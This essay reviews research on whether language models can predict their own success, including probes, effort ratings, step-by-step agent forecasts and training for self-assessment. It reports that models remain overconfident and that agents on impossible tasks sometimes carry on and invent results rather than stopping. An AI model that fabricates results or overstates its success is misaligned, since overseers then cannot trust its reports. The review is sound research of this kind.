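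A model's stated preferences matched its twins' probabilities about as well as they matched its own, and no correlation was higher than 0.25. The same was true when the researchers asked which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts were strings of random words, which have no correct continuation, so the only thing a model could consistently track was its own habits.

The models answered most of the questions about grammar correctly, so the questions didn't confuse them. Models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when asked than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned, while smaller models did worse when asked. A large model seems to learn English grammar both from learning to write English and from textbooks that describe it, and to answer questions using what it learned from the textbooks. Chomsky similarly thought that people's statements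 about their language can differ from the grammar they use.

I doubt that this tells us much about forecasts of ability. Whether a sentence is grammatical is a question about English, which a model has no particular reason to answer by consulting its own probabilities, whereas whether it can solve a problem is a question about the model itself. The method is still the most careful of those described here, and nobody seems to have applied it to forecasts of success. It would be easy enough to ask twin models which questions they can answer and check whether each one's forecasts fit its own results better than they fit its twin's.

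### Why a probe can find more than a model reports

On factual questions where two models differed, probes detected a small signal specific to the model, while Moran and Whiting found almost none in models' statements about themselves. Both findings could be true for several reasons.

A probe has an unfair advantage over the model because researchers train it on thousands of marked answers, while the model gets no such feedback when someone asks whether it can solve a problem. Moran and Whiting show how much this training can matter, using text instead of activations. They trained a simple classifier on a question's text and the reasoning a model wrote before its forecast, counting words such as "maybe" and "wait". On legal questions, the classifier predicted one Gemini model's success with an AUROC of 0.79, while the model's own forecasts were slightly worse than chance, at 0.47. The text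 contained useful signs of trouble that the model hadn't learned to interpret.

An experiment on a different kind of self-report shows that a model can carry information long before it learns to report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences and altered its activations for one of them, leaving the words unchanged. They asked the model which sentence it was. Early in training, a probe could identify the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. In an untrained version with random weights, a probe could still identify the sentence 37.2% of the time.

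The experiment shows that the gap between a probe and a model's reports can close. But the alterations were large and artificial, and a faint sign that the model has failed to retrieve a fact may be much harder to report. The layer also mattered a good deal. When Rubin and colleagues made the alteration a few layers later, the finished model found the right sentence only 37.7% of the time.

Training may also do little to teach models to report such signs. Moran and Whiting point out that when developers train a model on problems with checkable answers, admitting uncertainty and giving a confident wrong answer usually both earn no reward, so the model loses nothing by always sounding sure. Blandfort and Pawar similarly note that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

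They also suggest why some facts about a model should be easier for it to report than others. When a model reads a question, its activations may already contain the answer it will give, so researchers can train it to report something about that answer, as Binder and colleagues did. But how often it gives in to users on chemistry questions is a pattern over many conversations. No single set of activations contains that rate, and the model would need a record of those conversations to report it accurately. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models such a record, the models' forecasts improved, but an outside model that read the same record did better still.

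The probes' signal may also be less private than it seems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicted a model's success from its activations early in an answer. The probe did better than simple word counts, but it did not keep this advantage over a language model trained to predict success from the same text.

### Effort and ability

Confidence may be the wrong thing to ask models about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task, from programming to moral judgment, and then rate themselves from 1 to 10. Besides confidence, the ratings covered how much effort the task had taken, the model's ability to do it, how well the model understood it, and three things closer to feelings, such as how pleasant it was.

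Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence did. On the standard tasks, each model's best rating beat confidence by about 10 percentage points of AUROC for commercial models and 8 for open ones. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results makes this gain look somewhat larger than it would be in use. Effort worked best on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better on tasks that mainly required recalling facts. Ratings of feelings were of little use.

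On average, the model's effort ratings were closer to its actual performance than its confidence ratings were. This makes sense if effort is a cue to performance. People feel surer of answers that come to mind quickly, and a model may likewise have some sign of how much work a problem took. The model may also overstate its ability less when it rates effort, since it can call a task hard without calling itself incompetent.

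In a further experiment, the models thought about one of these qualities before a hard task and could then decline it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it was right on 35.2% of the questions it took after thinking about its confidence, and on 39.4% after thinking about effort. DeepSeek V3.2 gained a little from thinking about effort, GPT-5.2 mini did about equally well after thinking about either, and Gemini 3 Flash hardly declined the right questions in any condition.

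It is still uncertain whether these ratings are about the model itself. Larger models report less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the ratings don't depend only on the task. They also remain useful after controlling for an outside rating of the task's difficulty. But a strong model may simply rate everything as easier, which would not help predict the questions it will fail. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't claim to have found introspection, and they did not check whether Claude's effort ratings predict Claude's failures any better than GPT's ratings do.

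The game in which models can pass a question to a teammate has the same gap. A model's decision to answer a question itself correlated by as much as 0.32 with whether it had got that question right before. Some of the correlation remained after the researchers allowed for features such as the question's length, but they didn't allow for how hard it was for other models. In that game, at least, a model had to decide before answering, whereas models gave most of the effort ratings after the attempt, when they could look back at how it had gone.

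## Whether attempting a task improves the forecast

A model that has finished a task has evidence it lacked at the start, such as an error message or a search that found nothing. If competence shows only in the task, forecasts of success should become more accurate as the task proceeds. But improvement is also consistent with the storage view, because an attempt can reveal stored knowledge, so it would not show which view is right. A lack of improvement would be more surprising, because it would mean that a system can be partway through succeeding or failing and be unable to tell which.

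An ideal forecaster never gets worse at separating successes from failures when she gains evidence, because she can ignore anything useless and keep her earlier forecast. If a model's forecasts get worse during an attempt, the model is probably misinterpreting the new evidence.

### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, without attempting them. They switched reasoning off and warned the models that claiming to be able to solve a problem and then failing would have serious consequences. Every model still overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the problems better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank problems better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

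The second experiment tested whether models learn from results. In each trial, a model received nine contract offers in a row, with $1 to win or lose on each. For each offer, the model gave a forecast, accepted or declined, and learned the result if it accepted. It could solve half the problems, so accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. The 512 trials covered every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable problems, so a run of failures did not predict the result of the next contract.

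If a model accepts a share $a_s$ of the solvable problems and a share $a_f$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

$$\frac{a_s - a_f}{2}$$

Suppose a model starts by accepting 95% of the solvable problems and 85% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 5 cents a contract. It then becomes more cautious, accepts 70% of the solvable problems and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 20 cents. The gain may come entirely from requiring a higher forecast before it accepts. If the forecasts themselves are the same as before, its AUROC is unchanged and it is no better at telling the problems apart.

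Most of the real gains came this way. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of what it was offered, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

The models' forecasts fell less than their acceptances did, and every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. A small drop in confidence can lead to many more refusals if most of a model's forecasts are just above the level it requires to accept a contract. Barkan and colleagues found that models applied such a level quite consistently, so in that sense their decisions were reasonable, given forecasts that were too high.

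It is less clear whether the models learned anything about themselves. The instructions told them to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful, so some of their new caution may have come from following those instructions. The problems were also drawn from a pool of 271 that every model in the original line-up had solved and 193 that every one had failed. A model could therefore choose well just by knowing which problems are hard for models in general.

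### A forecast after every step

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models attempted 499 tasks that involved fixing faults in real software, and gave a new forecast after every tool call. AUROC was significantly higher after the attempt than after the first tool call for only four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models got to know each task. The Sonnet models all became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

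The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. The models quickly became confident on tasks they would complete, and more slowly became confident on tasks they would fail. Suppose a model starts by estimating a 60% chance of success on each of two tasks and will succeed at only one. After ten tool calls, it estimates 90% for the task it will complete and 65% for the other. After 40 calls, its estimates are 92% and 91%, so a little noise could reverse their order. The model had the evidence it needed at the tenth call, but its later estimates did not reflect it. Several Sonnet models did much better again when the researchers asked them to reflect on their submitted work.

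### How a plausible patch misleads

Kaddour and colleagues found even less benefit from seeing the work. They tested three models on 100 harder software tasks, and the models solved 35%, 22% and 27% of them. The "after" agent saw the finished patch (the proposed code change), but neither it nor the "before" agent could run the code. The table gives the AUROC at each point, with overconfidence in percentage points in brackets.

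| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.62 (+35) | 0.53 (+77) | 0.64 (+37) |
| 25% of steps | 0.53 (+32) | 0.49 (+65) | 0.62 (+31) |
| 50% of steps | 0.51 (+28) | 0.64 (+58) | 0.52 (+10) |
| 75% of steps | 0.53 (+12) | 0.64 (+45) | 0.52 (−10) |
| After | 0.58 (+39) | 0.51 (+55) | 0.55 (+34) |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the attempt than after it, but none of the three differences is significant. With so few successes, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The shared direction is only weak evidence, since three independent differences would all go the same way by chance one time in four. The safer conclusion is that seeing the patch gave no clear benefit.

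During the attempt, the models became less confident, but by about the same amount whether the attempt was going to succeed or fail. Claude's forecasts fell by 46 points on its successes and 38 on its failures, when they should have fallen more on the failures. The instructions told the agent to look for signs of confusion, which may have caused part of the doubt. The doubt was gone once an agent saw a finished patch.

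For example, one task was to make a new dark-mode setting available in qutebrowser, a web browser. The "before" agent gave a 45% chance of success. It thought the biggest risk was that the coding agent would need the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on, and had no reference to look it up in. The "after" agent read a patch that added the option and handled different software versions. It said the logic "seems sound" and gave an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

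A patch with the wrong name in it can look as tidy as one with the right name, so reading the patch gives little evidence about the first agent's worry but plenty of reassurance about everything else. The first agent had to ask what could go wrong, while the second had a patch that looked like an answer. Similarly, people feel surer that they know an answer when more fragments come to mind, including wrong ones.

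Kaddour and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the "after" agent to look for bugs before it gave a forecast. Overconfidence fell to 26, 40 and 20 points. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts about equally on good and bad patches, so they were no better at distinguishing the two. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more on bad patches, and their AUROC rose to 0.57 and 0.64 respectively, though these gains were not significant either.

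These results bear more on reviewing an attempt than on making one. A separate agent gave each forecast, and the "after" agent did not see the record of the work, including its errors and dead ends. An agent that had done the work and could run its own tests might judge better.

### Newer models on long searches

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, including the more recent Kimi K2.6, on questions that take many web searches to answer. The models stated their confidence at each step, and this time the forecasts improved, but only near the end. Halfway through, stated confidence and all the measures based on word probabilities had average AUROCs of 0.60 or lower. At 90% of the way, all were still below 0.70. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85.

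Li and colleagues think the early forecasts were poor because the models kept changing direction. One question asked for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The model first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence, but that confidence applied to a search it soon gave up. It switched to the Nobel Prize clue, then combined the two clues and found the man. In that question set, 87% of attempts included at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 changes. Confidence had little relation to success until the last change, after which the relation was clearer.

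This is the best evidence here that a forecast can depend on the course of the attempt. At the start, the path that will decide the outcome does not exist yet, so the model would have to predict how its own reasoning would change. This fits the assembly view well, although a model could store everything it needs for searching and still be unable to predict which search will work.

The late rise may also have a simpler cause. Once the model has a candidate answer, it can check that answer against every clue in the question, so its final confidence may mostly reflect whether the clues fit. Consistent with this, final AUROC averaged about 0.89 on the English web-search questions and 0.79 on a set of expert-level academic questions, where an answer is presumably harder to check. If the gain comes from checking, that would also help explain why Kaddour and colleagues' agents gained nothing from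 a finished patch that they could only read.

Halfway forecasts were better on command-line tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for three of the models. Li and colleagues point out that a command can change files and so limit what the agent can do next, whereas an abandoned search does not. The agents did change direction less often on these tasks. By the end, AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.87, so attempting a technical task can improve newer models' forecasts.

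The models remained overconfident, however. Halfway through the searches, their average confidence was 77%, but they succeeded 31% of the time. At the end, their average confidence was still 65%. Their confidence nevertheless ranked attempts well enough to be useful. Of the attempts with final confidence below 80%, 95% failed, though these made up fewer than half of all failures. Of the attempts with confidence below 80% halfway through, 68% failed, compared with 62% of attempts overall.

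### The task or the attempt

A good AUROC partway through a task does not by itself show that a model can tell how its attempt is going. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, lists three reasons why confidence might be higher at a step of a successful attempt than of a failed one: the task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or it may be near its end.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of its attempts at easy tasks and 20% of its attempts at hard ones, and always forecasts those rates. If half the attempts are at each kind, its AUROC is 0.80, entirely because its forecasts separate easy tasks from hard ones. It gives the same forecast for successful and failed attempts at the same task, so its AUROC within a single task is 0.5.

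The length of an attempt can mislead in a similar way, because failing agents often take longer. Hathidara studied recordings of a small agent in three simulated environments, including an online shop. A predictor that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86. The agent's own stated confidence, without any training, scored between 0.46 and 0.58.

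The clearest test is therefore to compare several attempts at the same task at the same step. Neither Barkan and colleagues nor Kaddour and colleagues did this. Li and colleagues came closer by checking that, even among tasks of similar difficulty, confidence became more informative after the last change of direction.

### Tasks that turn out to be impossible

Sometimes the only way to find out that a task is impossible is to attempt it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, altered feasible tasks to make them impossible. In one, an agent has to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Feasibility in this sense depends only on the task, so an agent can correctly judge that a task is feasible and still fail at it for lack of skill.

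The agents ran on GPT-5.5, a later model than the ones Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues used. On 64 impossible command-line tasks, the agents identified the obstacle in 54 (84.4%). They responded properly, by stopping, giving the right reason and not inventing a result, in only 26 (40.6%). So an agent can discover that it will fail and still not act on this.

Obstacles that appeared only during the work were the hardest to handle. In a simulated shop, for example, an agent might find out that an order belonged to somebody else only when it opened the record. Chen and colleagues searched for instructions and control programs that would help the agents stop when they should and finish what they could. Even with the best of these, agents stopped properly on 44% of the command-line tasks with late obstacles, compared with 65% to 97% when the obstacle was there to see from the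 start. In the shop, the figures were 24% and about 67%. (There were only nine late obstacles among the command-line tasks, so the first figure is rough.)

An agent that has already begun a task may carry on because it has a plan and has made some progress. But when the researchers asked the shop agents once to reconsider, the agents corrected 58% of their wrong judgments about feasibility and reversed only 2.5% of their right ones. Some of that improvement may have come from evidence the agents gathered after their first judgment.

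### A few marked trials

An agent judges its own work by how the work looks to it. If somebody marks the work, the agent no longer has to rely on appearances, and even a few marks can help a lot. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, estimated three small models' accuracy on seven kinds of multiple-choice question from a few marked answers, then checked the estimates against the remaining questions. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The estimates in the last column use no marks, only the model's average confidence in its chosen answers.

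| Model | 1 marked answer | 4 | 16 | 64 | Confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9 | 17.6 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.3 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

This is close to what simple sampling would give. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and we mark $n$ answers, the average error is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When $p$ is 70%, the error is about 9 points with 16 marked answers and 4.6 with 64. Halving the error takes four times as many marked answers.

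For the two older models, four marked answers predicted performance better than the models' confidence on all the questions. For the newest, confidence predicted it better than 16 marked answers. But this confidence comes from the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so the model has to do the task, processing every question and its options, before the forecast can be made.

Marked trials give an average for a kind of task, like the basketball player's tally of free throws. Unlike confidence, they can't be used to pick out the questions a model will get wrong. In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, the models never lowered their average forecasts towards 50%. A plain tally would soon have corrected that, but the models could not have used it to choose which contract to decline.

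Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, combine the two kinds of evidence. They record a model's past tasks, its stated confidence on each, and whether its answer was marked correct. After the model answers a new question, a program finds the 50 past cases most similar in subject and stated confidence, and calculates how often the model was right in them. If the model states 90% confidence but was right in only 30 of the 50 cases, the program's estimate is 60%. The model then reads some of these cases and restates its confidence, and the final estimate is the average of that figure and the program's.

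The tests covered four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on nine sets of tasks. The usual alternative is to have a model answer ten times and measure how often its answers agree. The record separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as this method in 23 of 24 comparisons, and its probabilities were much closer to the true success rates. On tasks for agents, discarding the 10% of attempts with the lowest estimates raised the success rate by up to 8.7 percentage points.

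A record from another model usually worked nearly as well as the model's own, but it failed where the two models made different mistakes. For most tasks, then, the record mainly provides information about what models in general get wrong, and a model needs its own record only where its mistakes differ from those of other models.

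## Whether self-assessment can be taught without changing the ability

Researchers can use a record of a model's past results to correct its forecasts of its own performance without changing the model. They can also train the model on those results so that it forecasts better without the record. But the same weights produce both its forecasts and its answers, so training that improves the forecasts may also change what the model can do.

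Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems, and we train it to predict which 60. After training, it picks out exactly those 60, but the training has damaged it and it can now solve only 20. At least 40 of its predictions are therefore wrong, although all of them would have been right for the original model. To find out whether the training worked, we have to retest the model and compare its predictions with the new results.

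In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to assess their own abilities. Before training, each model attempted every question five times. The researchers then labelled each question "solve" if the model could do it and "delegate" if the model should pass it to a stronger one.

A mathematics problem counted as "solve" if at least one of the model's five attempts was correct, because a model is unlikely to guess an open-ended answer. The science questions were multiple choice, so the researchers shuffled the options between attempts and required three correct answers. Since one correct answer was enough in mathematics, "solve" there doesn't mean that the model's next attempt will probably succeed.

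### Imitation and reward

The researchers then trained each model to choose the label before answering. In the simplest method, the model imitated the label alone. In two others, it imitated an explanation followed by the label. The model itself wrote the explanations for one of these methods, and a much larger model wrote them for the other.

The last method was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model wrote a short analysis and a decision, and earned +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. It did this 16 times for each question, and training compared each reward $R$ with the rest of the group:

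$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If 12 of the 16 decisions match the label, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each correct decision gets an $A$ of 0.58 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −1.73 and becomes less likely. If all 16 decisions are the same, every $A$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This was a problem with the Qwen3 models, which chose "solve" almost every time. The researchers therefore began with questions on which a model had made both decisions at least once.

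They scored the decisions by macro F1, which stops a model from doing well by always choosing the commoner label. For each label,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{number of times the model chose it correctly}}{\text{number of times the model chose it} + \text{number of times it was correct}}$$

and macro F1 is the average for the two labels. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 questions. If it always says "solve", it is right 80% of the time, but its F1 is 0.89 for "solve" and 0 for "delegate", which average 0.44. If it delegates 15 questions, 12 of them correctly, the two figures are 0.93 and 0.69, and macro F1 is 0.81.

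The table shows the results on mathematics for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. The last column gives its accuracy at solving problems after training as a percentage of its accuracy before.

| Training | Macro F1 | Solving performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 100% |
| Imitating the label | 0.40 | 10.5% |
| Imitating its own explanation and the label | 0.68 | 91.9% |
| Imitating a larger model's explanation and the label | 0.69 | 73.1% |
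| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 98.8% |

The six models kept an average of 33.7% of their solving performance on mathematics after learning to imitate bare labels, and about 100% after reinforcement learning. After imitation, the two largest Qwen models kept more than 84%, while the other four kept less than 14%. One likely reason for the loss is that a model trained to answer a mathematics problem with a single word may keep doing so when asked to solve it.

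Imitation can do less damage than this. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues left Qwen3-1.7B's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights to imitate explanations and labels. The model kept 99% of its performance and had a macro F1 of 0.73. Reinforcement learning still scored higher, at 0.84.

The average could stay the same even if a model gained some abilities and lost others, so for two of the models the researchers also compared the labels of individual questions before and after reinforcement learning. About 4.5% of the labels changed. Because each label was based on only five attempts, about 5.4% would have changed by chance if the same model had been measured twice. With 32 attempts at each question, the researchers found reliable changes in only 32 of 4,848 comparisons, all on programming problems. They could have missed small changes, but reinforcement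 learning seems to have left these models' abilities almost unchanged.

### What the trained model has learned

Much of the improvement may come from recognising broad kinds of problem. The mathematics questions came from three sources, including AIME, a hard school competition, and a model could raise its score just by delegating most AIME problems. To check for this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions among questions from the same source. Qwen3-1.7B's macro F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Since it had started at 0.53, about three quarters of its gain required no knowledge of which AIME problems it could solve, and the rest did. All six models scored reliably higher with their actual decisions than with the shuffled ones, by 3 to 10 points.

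On programming problems, the researchers also compared two trained Qwen models with an unrelated model, OLMoE. The Qwen models' decisions correlated with their own success rates at 0.22 to 0.32 after allowing for OLMoE's success rates. The correlations with OLMoE's success rates, after allowing for the Qwen models' own, were only 0.04 to 0.09. The decisions therefore reflect more than a problem's difficulty for OLMoE, but they could still reflect its difficulty for most Qwen models, or for most stronger models. A better test would be to have each trained Qwen model choose questions for the other. Yang and colleagues swapped models this way on mathematics, but compared only how many questions each attempted, not which ones.

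Training a probe can't damage the model, but probes trained on the same labels gave worse forecasts than reinforcement learning. On mathematics, the probes had a macro F1 of 0.70 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.71 for Qwen3-4B, against 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning. On science, they scored 0.55 and 0.56, against 0.66 and 0.67.

The models trained with reinforcement learning had an advantage over the probes, though, because they could write before deciding. They were told to explain their decision but were not forbidden to solve the problem. They wrote a median of 81 to 384 tokens before deciding, depending on the model and subject, which is enough to work through an easy word problem but hardly enough for a long competition problem. They may therefore have learned to attempt the problem quickly and report how it went, as Moran and Whiting's reasoning models did.

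The researchers tested how much writing the analysis first mattered by asking trained models to give the decision first. Macro F1 for Qwen3-1.7B stayed at about 0.80 on mathematics. On science, it fell from 0.67 to 0.62 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Qwen3-4B. Some of this decline may come from the unfamiliar order, since the models had always written the analysis first in training.

So written work explains little of the smallest model's success on mathematics, and at most part of its success on science. The model could still do some of the task silently while reading the question, but it can't complete many steps that way. It seems to have learned mostly assessment, meaning that it can decide without first producing a solution.

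Attempting the questions can still give a better forecast. When Qwen3-4B answered each science question five times and the researchers used the agreement among its answers as the forecast, macro F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. On mathematics, the trained model scored slightly higher, 0.80 against 0.78, and it needed only about 150 tokens per question.

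### Descriptions of an earlier self

The clearest case of a self-description lagging behind the model came from training it to imitate bare labels. As Qwen3-4B trained on science questions, its decisions increasingly agreed with the original labels. Meanwhile its ability collapsed, and its decisions agreed less and less with labels based on what it could still do. Someone checking only the original labels would have thought the training was going well.

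Blandfort and Pawar met the same problem when they tried to teach models about their own behaviour. They asked models yes-or-no questions about their views and how they would behave, and measured how much more readily each model endorsed something when that meant answering yes than when it meant answering no. They then showed the model a few questions of one kind and trained it to predict how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with yes. The table gives the results on 40 kinds of question that they kept out of training. The middle three columns are correlations between predicted and measured behaviour.

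| Model | Before training | After, with its new behaviour | After, with its old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed their behaviour. Llama changed most, and in Blandfort and Pawar's figures its predictions fit its new behaviour better than its old, although they say that it partly describes the model it used to be. Qwen's predictions fit its old behaviour better, which makes it the better example of a lag. Binder and colleagues had also found that GPT-4o's predictions mostly followed behaviour it had just learned from another model's answers. Self-descriptions can therefore keep up with a change in behaviour,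 but one can't assume that they have.

An obvious remedy is to measure the new behaviour and train again. Suppose that a model trained to report a rate of $r$% then behaves at a rate of

$$b(r) = 30 + \frac{r}{2}$$

In an invented example, a model shows some behaviour 40% of the time. If we train it to report 40%, the behaviour rises to 50%. Retraining the original model to report 50% gives 55%, and retraining it to report 55% gives 57.5%. The gap between the reported and actual rates halves each round, and the report becomes accurate at 60%, where $b(r) = r$ and $b(r)$ is the actual rate after training the model to report $r$. If the actual rate changed by more than the reported rate did, the rounds would never settle. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, and the figures in the table come from a single round. The labels that Yang and colleagues collected before reinforcement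 learning stayed usable because the models' abilities hardly changed.

### Why one kind of training transferred and the other didn't

Yang and colleagues found that self-assessment often transferred to new subjects. After reinforcement learning on science alone, Qwen3-1.7B's self-assessment score on mathematics was 0.79, almost as high as after training on mathematics. Training on mathematics raised its score on programming problems from 0.36 to 0.64. Transfer from mathematics to science was weaker for Qwen3-4B. Its science score rose from 0.42 to 0.51 after training on mathematics, compared with 0.64 after training on science.

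Blandfort and Pawar's training transferred much less. The average correlation between a model's self-reports and its behaviour on the other evaluations rose from 0.06 to 0.08 for Llama and from 0.03 to 0.07 for Gemma. Gemma improved a good deal on one evaluation, about decisions that affect people from different groups, but part of that gain came because its behaviour became more like other models' and so easier to predict.

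Their explanation is that a model's activations may already contain information about a single response, but not about how often the model does something across many situations, which it can only memorise. When they trained models to predict features of single responses, such as the second word, Llama's accuracy on kinds of question it hadn't trained on rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its descriptions of its general tendencies barely improved.

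This could explain the difference between the two papers. Yang and colleagues asked for a decision about one question at a time, and their probes show that the activations contain some information about the outcome. If a sign of difficulty looks similar in mathematics and programming, a model that learns to use it in one can use it in the other.

But the papers also differ in other ways. Some of the transfer in macro F1 may come only from the models delegating more often. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B attempted every programming problem. Afterwards it delegated 17% of them, and delegating that many at random would have raised its score from 0.36 to about 0.46. A general change of this kind would not raise the correlations that Blandfort and Pawar used. Difficulty in one school subject may also resemble difficulty in another more than a habit of saying yes resembles discrimination or giving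 in to users. One paper's best results came from reinforcement learning, while the other used imitation. That can't be the whole explanation, because imitation also transferred from science to mathematics, with scores of 0.66 to 0.75.

A third experiment fits the suggestion about single questions. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models from three families to predict things like whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. The models improved overall, with some transfer to kinds of prediction they hadn't trained on. Most of the predictions were about a particular prompt, as the suggestion requires, but the training was also reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter. Zeng and colleagues add that the gains may not come from privileged access.

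The reason for the difference is therefore unresolved. Researchers could test the suggestion by taking a model that has learned to judge single chemistry problems and asking it how many out of 100 it would solve. If a model can report only what is in its activations for one problem, averaging its judgments of the individual problems should give a much better estimate than the number it gives when asked about all 100.
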